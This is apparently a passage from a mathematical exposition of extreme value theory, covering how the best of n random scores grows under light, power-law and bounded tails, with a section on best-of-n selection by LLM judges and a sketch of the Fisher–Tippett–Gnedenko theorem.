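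The spread follows from the slope of x^p at u(n), which is p·u(n)^(p−1). The steeper the slope, the faster the survival function falls and the less the best score varies. Its standard deviation is about

(1.28/p)·(log n)^(1/p − 1).

For p = 1 this is constant, and for any p above 1 it shrinks as n grows.

| p | u(10) | u(1,000) | u(1,000,000) | Standard deviation of the best at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
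| 1 | 2.30 | 6.91 | 13.82 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 2.63 | 3.72 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 0.04 |

Going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles log n, which multiplies the characteristic value by 2 when p = 1, 1.41 when p = 2 and 1.19 when p = 4. For very large p, the scores almost have a ceiling at 1. With p = 20, going from ten candidates to a million raises the characteristic value by only 9%, from 1.04 to 1.14. If p is below 1, the tail is heavy, and the spread grows with n instead of shrinking.

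Few real scores have a survival function of exactly this form. Gasull, López-Salcedo and Utzet (2013), in *Maxima of Weibull-like distributions and the Lambert W function*, study tails close to K·x^q·exp(−C·x^p) for constants K, q, C and p. The Gaussian is one of these, with p = 2, C = 1/2 and q = −1. The leading term of the growth law is ((log n)/C)^(1/p). K and q affect only the correction, which can be as large as the leading term.

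Their motivating problem was how a satellite navigation receiver detects whether a satellite is in view. The receiver measures signal power at many combinations of frequency and time delay, anywhere from ten to a million, and compares the highest reading with a threshold. Each reading roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared Gaussians, here between 10 and 20 of them.

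If each reading is the sum of 20 squared Gaussians, then p = 1, C = 1/2 and q = 9, so the leading term is 2 log n. For a million readings this is 27.6, but the true characteristic value is 65.4. The usual correction raises the estimate only to 49.3, while a longer formula that the three propose gives 64.0. If a designer wanted about one in a million readings of pure noise to exceed the threshold on average, 49.3 would be far too low, because hundreds would be expected to exceed it.

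## Power-law tails: growth as a power of n

The Pareto distribution is a pure power law. In units where its lowest score is 1, its survival function is x^(−α), so the 1/n recipe gives the characteristic value

u(n) = n^(1/α).

A tenfold increase in n multiplies the typical best score by 10^(1/α), whatever the starting n. That factor is 4.6 for α = 1.5, 3.2 for α = 2, 2.2 for α = 3 and 1.6 for α = 5. For Gaussian scores, going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 multiplies the characteristic value by only 1.2, and the factor keeps falling towards 1 as n grows.

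### The average best score

A Pareto score with a share S of the distribution above it equals S^(−1/α). The best score is therefore

M_n = n^(1/α) · (n·S_n)^(−1/α),

where S_n is again the share above the best. For large n, n·S_n behaves like an exponential variable with mean 1, so the average of the second factor is close to the area under t^(−1/α)·e^(−t) from zero to infinity. That area is Γ(1 − 1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This gives

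E[M_n] ≈ Γ(1 − 1/α) · n^(1/α).

For α = 2 the gamma factor is √π, so the average best score is about 1.77√n. Newman integrates over the distribution of the maximum instead and gets the exact average, which in the notation used here is

E[M_n] = Γ(n + 1)·Γ(1 − 1/α) / Γ(n + 1 − 1/α).

The approximation is within about 0.1% of this at n = 100 for every α in the table.

| α | u(100) | Average best of 100 | u(1,000) | Average best of 1,000 | u(1,000,000) | Average best of 1,000,000 |
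|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21.5 | 57.8 | 100 | 268 | 10,000 | 26,789 |
| 2 | 10 | 17.7 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 1,000 | 1,772 |
| 3 | 4.64 | 6.29 | 10 | 13.5 | 100 | 135 |
| 5 | 2.51 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.64 | 15.8 | 18.5 |

Even for α = 5, the best of a million draws is on average about 53 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 for Gaussian scores. A single draw averages 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.32.

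As with Gaussian scores, there is an upper bound that doesn't need independence. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) derives it for a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero, and the same steps work without the shift. The chance that at least one of n candidates beats x is at most the sum of their separate chances, n·x^(−α). The average best score is at most u plus the area under this curve beyond u, for any u we choose. Taking u = n^(1/α) gives

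E[M_n] ≤ (α/(α − 1)) · n^(1/α).

For α = 2 and n = 1,000 the bound is 63.2, and the true average for independent draws is 56.1.

Correlation can still lower the best score. *Distribution and Dependence of Extremes in Network Sampling Processes* (2014) estimates the largest number of connections held by any member that a random walk through a social network visits. Successive members on the walk are related, so the paper replaces n by nθ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when high values cluster more. If θ is a quarter and α = 2, clustering halves the typical best score.

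### When the average is infinite

The gamma factor is 10.5 for α = 1.1 and about 100 for α = 1.01. For α = 1 or less, the average best score is infinite, because the average of a single draw is infinite and the best of n is never below the first draw.

With α = 1, the chance that the best score exceeds some very high x is about n/x. Doubling x halves that chance but doubles the score, so each further doubling of the range adds about 0.69n to the average. The range can double without limit, so the average is infinite.

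Every actual search still returns a finite score. Newman explains that when the average is infinite, averages taken over repeated experiments never settle down, because every so often one result is enormous. The power laws he fitted to the sizes of solar flares and wars have infinite averages. The average largest value grows like n^(1/α) only for α above 1, although Newman states this for every positive α. For α of 1 or less, that average is infinite, but the median largest value still grows like n^(1/α). The median is about (n/log 2)^(1/α), or 1,443 for α = 1 and n = 1,000.

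### Searches of the same size can differ greatly

For Gaussian scores, a larger search makes the best score more predictable. For Pareto scores it doesn't. The chance that the best score is at most x times n^(1/α) is

(1 − x^(−α)/n)^n,

which tends to exp(−x^(−α)) as n grows. This limit is the Fréchet distribution. It doesn't contain n, so the best score varies by the same factor around u(n) in a search of a million as in a search of a thousand.

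The table gives the range, in multiples of u(n), that contains the best score nine times out of ten. The last column is the chance that the best scores from two independent searches of the same size differ by more than a factor of three. For a general factor r, this chance is 2/(1 + r^α) when n is large.

| α | Best score ÷ u(n), nine times in ten | Two equal searches differ more than threefold |
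|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.48 to 7.2 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.58 to 4.4 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.69 to 2.7 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.80 to 1.8 | 0.8% |

For Gaussian scores the range is 0.89 to 1.26 at n = 1,000 and 0.95 to 1.12 at n = 1,000,000.

Suppose two laboratories each try 1,000 of Jones's recipes, and productivity follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2. There is a one-in-five chance that one laboratory's best recipe will be more than three times as productive as the other's, even though both searched equally well. The tail affects the size of this lead but not which laboratory has it.

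When α is above 2, the standard deviation of the best score also grows in proportion to n^(1/α). For large n, it is about 31% of the average best score when α = 5 and 68% when α = 3. When α is 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite. As *Theory of Financial Risk* points out, the best of n power-law draws has a power-law tail with the same index as a single draw.

The average best score can therefore be a poor guide to what one search will find. With α = 2, only 27% of large searches reach the average. With α = 1.1, only 7% do, and someone who can run just one search would do better to plan around the median.

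### The best and the second best

The ratio of the best score to the second best has a very simple law. Suppose the second-best score is y. The best is then a draw about which we know only that it exceeds y, so the chance that it exceeds ry is (ry)^(−α) divided by y^(−α). The y cancels, and

P(best/second best > r) = r^(−α).

*Logarithm of ratios of two order statistics and regularly varying tails* (Jordanova and Stehlík, 2019) proves a more general result for the ratio of any two ranked Pareto scores, which implies this formula for every n ≥ 2. With α = 2, the best score is more than double the second best 25% of the time and more than ten times as high 1% of the time. With α = 1, these chances are 50% and 10%. The median ratio of the best score to the second best is 2^(1/α), or 1.41 for α = 2.

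Klebanov, Kakosyan and Karlova (2016), in *Outliers, the Law of Large Numbers, Index of Stability and Heavy Tails*, use this ratio to define an outlier as a largest value that exceeds the next by at least a chosen factor. They argue that the ratio also explains intuitively why sample averages don't converge when α is below 1. Even if positive and negative values are equally likely, the largest value often exceeds the others by too much for values of the opposite sign to cancel it.

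The gap measured as a difference behaves quite differently under the three main kinds of unbounded tail.

| n | Gaussian (standard deviation 1): average gap | Exponential (mean 1): average gap | Pareto (α = 2): average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 1 | 2.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 1 | 28.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 1 | 886 |

For exponential scores, the gap between the best and second-best candidates is the final stage of the Geiger-counter example, and *Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas* (Schehr and Majumdar, 2013) shows that its distribution is the same for every n. For Pareto scores, the average gap is exactly 1/α of the average best score. If the best candidate turns out to be unusable and the searcher has to take the runner-up, the average loss for α = 2 is half the average best score, however many candidates there were. For a Gaussian search of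 a thousand candidates, the average loss is less than a third of a standard deviation.

Sabhapandit and Majumdar (2007), in *Density of near-extreme events*, ask whether the maximum is isolated or has many other values close to it. For survival functions like exp(−x^p), they find that the typical gap shrinks with n if p is above 1 and grows if p is below 1. They also compare the theory with a 4,000-year reconstruction of summer temperatures in western Siberia. Those temperatures are roughly Gaussian and crowd near the maximum about as much as the theory predicts.

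Another measure of crowding is the number of other candidates that score at least half as much as the winner. For Pareto scores, this number averages about 2^α − 1, which is 3 for α = 2, whether the search drew a thousand candidates or a million. For Gaussian scores with mean 0, it averages about 55 in a search of a thousand and about 8,000 in a search of a million.

### Tails that look Gaussian in the middle

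Many distributions have a power-law tail without being Pareto. One example is the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric and bell-shaped, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)). Its survival function is close to 1/(πx) for large x, so α = 1 and u(n) is about n/π. The average best score is infinite for every n ≥ 2.

Student's t distribution, which statisticians use to judge averages of small samples, is also bell-shaped. Its tail index equals its parameter, called the degrees of freedom. With 1 degree of freedom it is the Cauchy distribution, and as the degrees of freedom increase it approaches the Gaussian. With 3 degrees of freedom, the survival function is close to 1.10·x^(−3) for large x, and u(n) is about (1.10n)^(1/3).

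The next table gives characteristic values after rescaling each distribution so that half its draws lie between −1 and 1.

| Distribution | u(4) | u(10) | u(100) | u(1,000) | u(1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 1.90 | 3.45 | 4.58 | 7.05 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1 | 2.03 | 4.63 | 8.11 | 34.1 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 | 2.14 | 5.94 | 13.4 | 135 |
| Cauchy | 1 | 3.08 | 31.8 | 318 | 318,310 |

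At n = 10, the characteristic value of the Cauchy distribution is already well above the Gaussian's, but that of the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom is only 7% higher. Ten or twenty scores would rarely be enough to tell the t distribution from the Gaussian, yet at n = 1,000,000 its characteristic value is almost five times the Gaussian's. A good Gaussian fit to the bulk of the scores is therefore weak evidence about a large search, and estimating α from the highest scores is also difficult.

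Growth also follows the power law closely only when n is large. For the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, going from 10 candidates to 100 multiplies the characteristic value by 2.28, while the power law gives 10^(1/5), or about 1.58. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies it by 4.2, close to the power law's 3.98.

### Regular variation

The condition that all these distributions share is regular variation. In plain words, sufficiently far out, doubling the score always divides the survival function by about the same number, 2^α, and the same holds for tripling or any other factor. Formally, for every positive t,

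(1 − F(tx)) / (1 − F(x)) → t^(−α) as x grows.

A Pareto distribution satisfies this exactly from its lowest score upwards, while the Cauchy and t distributions satisfy it only in the limit. *Risk concentration under second order regular variation* (2017) describes regular variation as the usual basis for studying heavy tails. Regular variation is also necessary and sufficient for the persistent spread described above. Carpentier and Valko (2014) note in *Extreme bandits* that the rescaled best score converges to a Fréchet distribution with index α if and only if the survival function varies regularly with that index.

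A regularly varying survival function has the form x^(−α)·L(x), where L is slowly varying, meaning that L(tx)/L(x) tends to 1 as x grows, for every positive t. Constants and logarithms are slowly varying. Doubling x raises log x by 10% at x = 1,000 and by 5% at x = 1,000,000.

If L converges to a constant C, the characteristic value is about (Cn)^(1/α), so C multiplies the best score by a fixed factor without changing its growth rate. Carpentier and Valko prove that the average best score is close to Γ(1 − 1/α)·(Cn)^(1/α) when α is above 1 and the survival function approaches C·x^(−α) fast enough.

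Carpentier and Valko need this result because they study a searcher who can draw from several sources and wants the single highest value. One of their examples is finding a compromised computer on a network by its unusually large bursts of connections. Suppose source A gives Pareto scores with α = 3, while source B gives a score of 0 in 99% of draws and otherwise a Pareto score with α = 1.5. The average score is 1.5 from A and 0.03 from B. The characteristic values are n^(1/3) for A and (n/100)^(2/3) for B, which are equal at n = 10,000. With a million draws, the best score is about 100 from A and about 464 from B. A method that seeks the highest average would choose A and do worse. Carpentier and Valko's algorithm instead estimates α and C for each source as it draws, and chooses the source with the highest optimistic forecast of its best score.

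A factor L that keeps growing can distort the apparent growth exponent. Suppose a score is the product of two independent Pareto factors, each with α = 2. Its survival function is (1 + 2 log x)/x², so the tail index is still 2, but L grows like a logarithm. Setting the survival function equal to 1/n and solving numerically gives characteristic values of 27.6, 101 and 4,206 for n = 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000, compared with 10, 31.6 and 1,000 for a single factor. For very large n, the growth is like √(n log n) instead of √n. Fitting a pure power law to the values at n = 1,000 and 1,000,000 would give an α of about 1.85. In general, u(n) is n^(1/α) times a slowly varying function of n, so the exponent 1/α is right in the long run, but the apparent exponent can be off over any range that a real search covers.

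Some tails fall outside this family. If the survival function is itself slowly varying, such as 1/log x for x above e, then α is zero and the characteristic value u(n) is e^n, which is about 22,000 for ten candidates and 485 million for twenty. Ipsen, Maller and Resnick (2017), in *Ratios of Ordered Points of Point Processes with Regularly Varying Intensity Measures*, describe how the ratio of best to second best distinguishes these cases. They credit Smid and Stam (1975) with proving that the ratios between successive top scores converge to power laws exactly when the tail is regularly varying. For slowly varying tails, the ratio of best to second best grows without limit. For tails that fall faster than every power of x, it tends to 1. This last group includes the Gaussian, the exponential and, despite its heavy tail, the lognormal.

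## Bounded scores: how fast the best approaches the ceiling

When scores have a ceiling x*, the useful quantity is the gap x* − M_n between the ceiling and the best score. How fast this gap shrinks depends on how common scores just below the ceiling are.

For uniform scores between 0 and 1, the gap between the best score and the ceiling equals the share of the distribution above the best, which averages 1/(n + 1). Once n is 10 or more, each tenfold increase in n therefore cuts the average gap by about nine tenths.

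### The endpoint law

Other bounded scores can be much more or much less common near the ceiling than uniform ones. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and

1 − F(x) = (1 − x)^β

for some positive β. The uniform distribution has β = 1. If β is below 1, candidates crowd towards the ceiling, and if β is above 1, they thin out. Setting the survival function equal to 1/n gives

x* − u(n) = n^(−1/β).

For the average, note that a candidate's gap is the share of the distribution above it, raised to the power 1/β. The share above the best has density n(1 − s)^(n−1), and integrating s^(1/β) against this gives

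E[x* − M_n] = Γ(n + 1)·Γ(1 + 1/β) / Γ(n + 1 + 1/β) ≈ Γ(1 + 1/β)·n^(−1/β).

| β | Average gap, n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Increase in n that halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.00019 | 0.000002 | 2 × 10^−12 | 1.4-fold |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 | 2-fold |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.088 | 0.028 | 0.00089 | 4-fold |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.058 | 32-fold |

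A candidate's gap to the ceiling is below g with probability g^β, so its reciprocal exceeds t with probability t^(−β), which is a Pareto distribution with tail index β. The results for Pareto scores therefore carry over to the gap. The best candidate's gap varies by the same factor from search to search however large n is. The chance that it exceeds t·n^(−1/β) is (1 − t^β/n)^n, which tends to exp(−t^β), the survival function of a Weibull distribution. With β = 2, the best candidate's gap is between 0.23 and 1.7 times n^(−1/2) in nine searches out of ten, and the gaps from two searches of the same size differ more than threefold a fifth of the time. When both gaps are tiny, though, the two best scores are still almost the same.

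*A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (2009) uses the same reciprocal to state the general condition, which is that the survival function at x* − 1/t must vary regularly as t grows. If the survival function is close to K(x* − x)^β near the ceiling, the gap is about (Kn)^(−1/β). Beta distributions are the standard example. Their density on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to x^(a−1)·(1 − x)^(b−1). The exponent β equals b, and a affects only K. With a = b = 2, the survival function is close to 3(1 − x)² near the ceiling, so the gap at n = 100 is about 0.058, compared with 0.1 if K were 1.

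An even weaker assumption is enough to determine the growth rate. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) studies a learner who draws options from an unlimited supply and can measure each one only through noisy trials. It assumes that the chance of an option lying within ε of the ceiling is between two constant multiples of ε^β. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018) restates this assumption in terms of ranks. The score exceeded by a share s of options is between C·s^(1/β) and C′·s^(1/β) below the ceiling, for two constants C and C′. Taking s = 1/n gives the endpoint law up to a constant. The 2015 paper also says that its assumption implies a Weibull limit, but this claim is slightly too strong. A survival function could oscillate between the two bounds all the way to the ceiling, and then the gap would shrink at the right rate without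 its rescaled distribution converging.

Some writers, including Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) in *Best-of-Tails*, call a bounded score's tail heavy when β is small, meaning that many candidates lie near the ceiling. Under the definition used here, no bounded score has a heavy tail, and a small β means that the best candidate soon gets close to the ceiling, leaving little room for improvement.

### Where β comes from

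Random search for the lowest point of a function shows how a large β can arise. Each candidate is a random point in d dimensions, and its score is minus the function's value there, so the ceiling is minus the function's minimum. Suppose the function rises like the square of the distance from its lowest point. To score within ε of the ceiling, a candidate must land within a distance proportional to √ε of that point. This region is a ball with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so β = d/2. The four rows of the table correspond to 1, 2, 4 and 10 dimensions.

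*Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) proves that the average gap of random search is at most a constant times n^(−2/d). *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (2026) also covers functions with other shapes. If the function rises like the distance to the power γ, the volume of the qualifying ball is proportional to ε^(d/γ), so β = d/γ, and the rescaled gap has a Weibull limit with exponent β. The limit holds even when measurements of the function are noisy. The algorithm moves to a new point only if the measured improvement exceeds a margin that shrinks over time, and the proof relies on the noise eventually staying within that margin.

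In 10 dimensions, then, halving the gap takes 32 times as many candidates. In 20 dimensions it takes about a thousand times as many.

### Why a large β can hide the ceiling

The gap n^(−1/β) can also be written as e^(−(log n)/β). When log n is much smaller than β, this is close to 1 − (log n)/β, and the best score is therefore close to

(log n)/β.

That is the growth law for an exponential distribution with mean 1/β, which has no ceiling. With β = 50, increasing n from 1 to 10 raises the characteristic value by 0.045, and the next two tenfold increases add 0.043 and 0.041. Someone who saw only these figures would have little reason to suspect a ceiling at 1. The characteristic value is 0.24 at a million candidates, and it takes 10^50 candidates to come within 0.1 of the ceiling.

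A bounded score can look Gaussian in the same way. Programmers used to generate approximately Gaussian numbers by adding twelve uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and subtracting 6. The result has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a ceiling of 6. It is close to 6 only if all twelve numbers are close to 1, so β = 12. For x between 5 and 6, the survival function is exactly (6 − x)^12/12!.

| n | Characteristic value, sum of twelve uniforms | Characteristic value, Gaussian |
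|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 3.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.33 | 4.75 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5.06 | 6.00 |

The two differ by only 3% at a thousand candidates, and the ceiling becomes obvious only in much larger searches. The characteristic value reaches 5.9 at about 5 × 10^20 candidates.

### Bounded scores of Gumbel type

Some scores have a ceiling but thin out so fast below it that no value of β fits. One example has the survival function

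1 − F(x) = exp(−1/(x* − x))

for every x below x*. A candidate comes within 0.1 of the ceiling with probability e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000, and within 0.05 with probability e^(−20), or 1 in 485 million. Setting the survival function equal to 1/n and taking logarithms gives

x* − u(n) = 1/log n.

The gap at the characteristic value is 0.43 for 10 candidates, 0.22 for 100, 0.14 for 1,000 and 0.072 for a million. Halving the gap requires squaring the number of candidates. Going from a thousand to a million candidates halves it once, and halving it again requires a trillion.

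Multiplying the distance to the ceiling by the density and dividing by the survival function gives an effective β that can be compared with the endpoint law. For the survival function (x* − x)^β, the result is β at every score. Here it is 1/(x* − x), which equals log n at the characteristic value. The effective β is therefore 6.9 at a thousand candidates and 13.8 at a million, and it keeps rising as n grows.

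The spread behaves differently too. At a score t above u(n), for small t, the survival function is about e^(−t(log n)²)/n. By the argument used for Gaussian scores, the best score is then

M_n ≈ x* − 1/log n + G/(log n)²,

where G is again a Gumbel variable. The random part shrinks faster than the gap, and at a million candidates its standard deviation is about 9% of the gap. Under the endpoint law that percentage would settle at a fixed value. These scores have the same limiting distribution as Gaussian ones, even though they have a ceiling.

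Fraga Alves and Neves (2013), in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*, study a wider family of distributions with survival function exp(−(x* − x)^(−b)), for which the gap between the best of n candidates and the ceiling x* is (log n)^(−1/b). A larger b makes the approach slower still. With b = 2, the gap at a million candidates is 0.27.

Fraga Alves and Neves wanted to estimate an unknown ceiling from a sample. They cite Einmahl and Magnus, who analysed athletics records but gave no ultimate record for several events because the data were too close to Gumbel type. Their own estimate takes the highest score in the sample and adds a weighted average of differences between other high scores. It can never fall below that highest score, whereas the usual estimators for the endpoint law sometimes do. But knowing the ceiling may help little in planning a search, since with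 b = 2 even the best of a million candidates falls well short of it.

### Scores exactly at the ceiling

If a positive share p of candidates score exactly the ceiling x*, the best of n candidates is below it with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls exponentially with n, as Yano and colleagues note for right-or-wrong answers and a perfect selector. With p = 10%, it is 35% for 10 candidates and 0.003% for 100.

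### Choosing the answer closest to the truth

A language model that rates another model's answers is often called a judge. Halder and Pehlevan (2026) show in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* that, in a simple mathematical model, the average error falls like 1/n² when an accurate judge chooses the best of n answers.

Their model replaces language with numbers. A program learns a linear rule from noisy examples and answers each new question with a number y drawn from a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. The judge scores each answer by −(y − μ)², where μ is the answer it treats as correct, so the ceiling is 0. If the judge is accurate, μ is the true answer and the gap to the ceiling is the squared error of the chosen answer.

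The exponent follows from the chance that an answer lands close to μ:

1. The squared error is below ε when y lies within √ε of μ.
2. The density of the answers is nearly constant over such a short interval, so this has probability of about 2√ε times the density at μ. It is proportional to ε^(1/2), so β = 1/2 and the gap shrinks like k^(−2).
3. The density at μ is e^(−λ/2)/(s√(2π)), where λ = (m − μ)²/s² measures how far off-centre the answers are. Setting the probability equal to 1/k gives a characteristic squared error of πs²e^λ/(2k²).
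4. The average gap is Γ(1 + 1/β) times the characteristic one. For β = 1/2 this factor is Γ(3) = 2, so the average squared error is about

πs²e^λ/k².

Halder and Pehlevan reach the same result using the distribution of the squared error, which is a chi-squared distribution shifted by λ. They check that the ratio used above to find the effective β tends to 1/2 at the ceiling, which gives a Weibull limit. They also check that the condition for a Gumbel limit fails.

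With s = 1 and answers centred on the truth, the formula gives an average squared error of 0.031 for 10 answers, and the exact value is about 0.025. If the answers are centred two standard deviations from the truth, the error for large k is about 55 (e^4) times as large. It still falls like 1/k², but reaching a given error takes 7.4 times as many answers.

The exponent 2 depends on measuring the squared error of a single number. Under the same assumptions, the absolute error would fall like 1/k. If an answer had d numbers and the judge scored the total squared error, β would be d/2, as in random search, so with ten numbers the error would fall only like k^(−0.2). The exponent also depends on the density of answers near the target. Halder and Pehlevan give a more general rate of k^(−2/(1+c)), where c describes how thinly the answers cover that region. This rate follows if the density vanishes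 at the target like the distance to the power c, because the chance of a squared error below ε is then proportional to ε^((1+c)/2).

They also tested real language models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. When the judge was a model trained to check each step of a solution, the share of wrong answers fell roughly as a power of k, though the exponent was not 2. Selection with this judge raised a Llama model's accuracy from 77% to 87%, while a general-purpose judge raised it by only one percentage point.

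This experiment supports the power-law form more than the mechanism behind it. Each answer is either right or wrong, so with a perfect judge, the failure rate on any one question would fall exponentially, like (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single answer is right. The average over many questions can still follow a power law if some are very hard. If the share of questions with p below ε is proportional to ε^b, the average failure rate falls like k^(−b), so the exponent b depends on the mix of questions in the test.

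## The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem: why there are only three limits

In the cases so far, when we shift and rescale the best score to suit the number of candidates, its distribution has approached one of three shapes: Gumbel for Gaussian and exponential scores, Fréchet for power-law scores, and Weibull for bounded scores that follow the endpoint law. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem rules out a fourth shape, provided the candidates are independent draws from one distribution.

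### What the theorem states

Without rescaling, the best score has no interesting limit. It climbs to the ceiling if there is one and grows without bound if there isn't. To see a stable shape, we subtract a location b_n and divide by a positive scale a_n. These are the norming constants, and the rescaled best has distribution function

P((M_n − b_n)/a_n ≤ x) = F(a_n x + b_n)^n.

Suppose that for some choice of constants this tends to a distribution function G(x) as n grows, at every x where G is continuous. Suppose also that G is non-degenerate, meaning that it doesn't put all its probability on a single point. Then, up to a shift and a stretch, G is one of the following:

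- Gumbel: exp(−e^(−x)) for every x
- Fréchet: exp(−x^(−α)) for x > 0, and 0 otherwise, for some α > 0
- Weibull: exp(−(−x)^β) for x < 0, and 1 otherwise, for some β > 0

The Weibull distribution is reflected onto the negative numbers here because M_n − x* is negative, with an absolute value equal to the gap between the best candidate and the upper bound.

The theorem would be false without the word "non-degenerate", because dividing the best score by a large enough a_n makes its limit a single point at zero, whatever the distribution.

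Two distributions are of the same type if shifting and stretching one gives the other, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The norming constants are never unique, but all choices that lead to a non-degenerate limit give the same type. Lo (2018) gives the precise result in *Weak Convergence (IIA)*. If constants a_n and b_n lead to one non-degenerate limit and constants a′_n and b′_n lead to another, then a′_n/a_n tends to some positive number A and (b′_n − b_n)/a_n tends to some number B. Replacing x by Ax + B in the first limit gives the second.

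A single formula covers all three types. Piterbarg and Rodionov (2021), in *Certain modern developments in stochastic extreme value theory*, state the theorem with it. In the notation used here it is

G_ξ(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), where 1 + ξx > 0.

The shape parameter ξ sets the type. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet type with α = 1/ξ, and a negative ξ gives the Weibull type with β = −1/ξ. At ξ = 0 we read the formula as its limit, exp(−e^(−x)), which is the Gumbel distribution. For instance, at x = 1 the term (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ) falls from 0.386 at ξ = 0.1 to 0.370 at ξ = 0.01, approaching e^(−1) ≈ 0.368. Pareto scores with α = 2 have ξ = 0.5, uniform scores have ξ = −1, and random search for the minimum of a smooth function in ten dimensions, where β = 5, has ξ = −0.2.

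### The best of many bests

The proof compares searches of different sizes. *Extremes and Records* credits the approach to Fisher and Tippett and later refinements to Gnedenko.

1. Draw nk candidates and divide them into k groups of n. The best of all nk candidates is the best of the k group winners, so F(x)^(nk) is F(x)^n raised to the power k.
2. Keep k fixed and let n grow. If we rescale with a_n and b_n, the distribution of each group winner tends to G, so the distribution of the overall best tends to G^k.
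3. If we instead rescale the overall best with a_nk and b_nk, the constants for a search of its full size, its distribution tends to G.
4. Both limits come from the same best score, so they have the same type. Hence there are numbers A_k > 0 and B_k such that

G(A_k x + B_k)^k = G(x) for every x.

A distribution G that satisfies this equation for every k is max-stable. If the candidates' scores follow G, the best of k scores also follows G, after a shift and a rescaling.

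The equation leaves very little freedom. Write h(x) for −log G(x), which is positive and falls as x rises. Taking logarithms turns the equation into

k·h(A_k x + B_k) = h(x).

The best of m winners, each the best of k draws, is the best of all km draws, so A_km = A_k·A_m. Apart from some very irregular solutions, which the full proof excludes, only powers of k satisfy this equation, so A_k = k^ξ for some number ξ.

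**If ξ = 0**, then A_k = 1 and the equation is k·h(x + B_k) = h(x). Moving a distance B_k to the right divides h by k. These distances satisfy B_km = B_k + B_m, so B_k = c·log k for some positive c. A function that falls by the same factor over equal distances is an exponential, so h(x) is a constant times e^(−x/c). G is therefore a Gumbel distribution, up to a shift and a stretch.

**If ξ is not 0**, there is one point x₀ that the stretch and shift leave where it is, namely x₀ = B_k/(1 − A_k). At that point the original equation becomes G(x₀)^k = G(x₀), and a number between 0 and 1 equals its own kth power only if it is 0 or 1. So x₀ is one end of the range of G. We can shift the scale to put it at zero, which leaves

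k·h(k^ξ·x) = h(x).

Multiplying x by k^ξ now divides h by k, so h is proportional to |x| to the power −1/ξ. But h must also fall as x rises. If ξ is positive, h falls as |x| grows, so the distribution lies on the positive numbers and is Fréchet. If ξ is negative, h rises as |x| grows, so the distribution lies on the negative numbers and is Weibull.

*Extremes and Records* assumes that the functions involved are smooth, which makes the equations easy to solve by calculus. Lo gives a longer proof without that assumption.

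Checking that all three distributions are max-stable takes one line each:

- Gumbel: G(x + log k)^k = exp(−k·e^(−x)/k) = exp(−e^(−x))
- Fréchet: G(k^(1/α)·x)^k = exp(−k·x^(−α)/k) = exp(−x^(−α))
- Weibull: G(k^(−1/β)·x)^k = exp(−k·(−x)^β/k) = exp(−(−x)^β)

These relations hold for every k, not only for large k. The best of ten draws from the Gumbel distribution is distributed like a single draw plus log 10, or 2.30. For the Fréchet distribution with α = 2, it is like a single draw multiplied by √10, or 3.16. For the Weibull distribution with β = 2, it is like a single draw with its distance below zero divided by 3.16.

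### Which scores lead to which limit

The domain of attraction of a limit is the set of score distributions whose rescaled maxima converge to it. For two of the types, membership depends on regular variation. A function varies regularly if multiplying its argument by a fixed factor multiplies its value, in the limit, by a fixed power of that factor. A distribution is in the Fréchet domain with index α exactly when its survival function varies regularly with exponent −α for large scores. It is in the Weibull domain exactly when scores have a finite ceiling x* and the share of candidates within ε of x* varies regularly, with exponent β, as ε → 0.

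The Gumbel domain needs a different condition. There must be a positive auxiliary function w(x) such that, for every t,

(1 − F(x + t·w(x))) / (1 − F(x)) → e^(−t) as x approaches the top of the range.

Among candidates that beat a high score x, the excess over x is roughly exponential with mean w(x). We can always take w(x) to be the average excess over x. For exponential scores, w is constant. For Gaussian scores with standard deviation 1, we can take w(x) = 1/x. The ratio with t = 1, which is the fraction of candidates above x that also beat x + w(x), is then 0.318 at x = 3 and 0.348 at x = 5, approaching its limit of 0.368. For lognormal scores whose logarithm has standard deviation 1, we can take w(x) = x/log x. As this example shows, w may grow with x, but it must grow more slowly than x.

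Piterbarg and Rodionov give an equivalent description for unbounded scores. Up to a factor that tends to a positive constant, the survival function of any distribution in the Gumbel domain has the form

exp(−∫ g(t)/w(t) dt),

where g tends to 1 and the slope of w tends to 0. They add that a similar statement holds for bounded scores.

There is also a single condition that covers every domain. Barbe (2008), in *An elementary approach to extreme values theory*, credits it to de Haan in 1970 and expresses it through quantiles. In terms of characteristic values, it requires the ratio

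(u(yn) − u(n)) / (u(zn) − u(n))

to have a limit as n grows, for almost all positive y and z. The limit is then (y^ξ − 1)/(z^ξ − 1), or log y/log z if ξ = 0.

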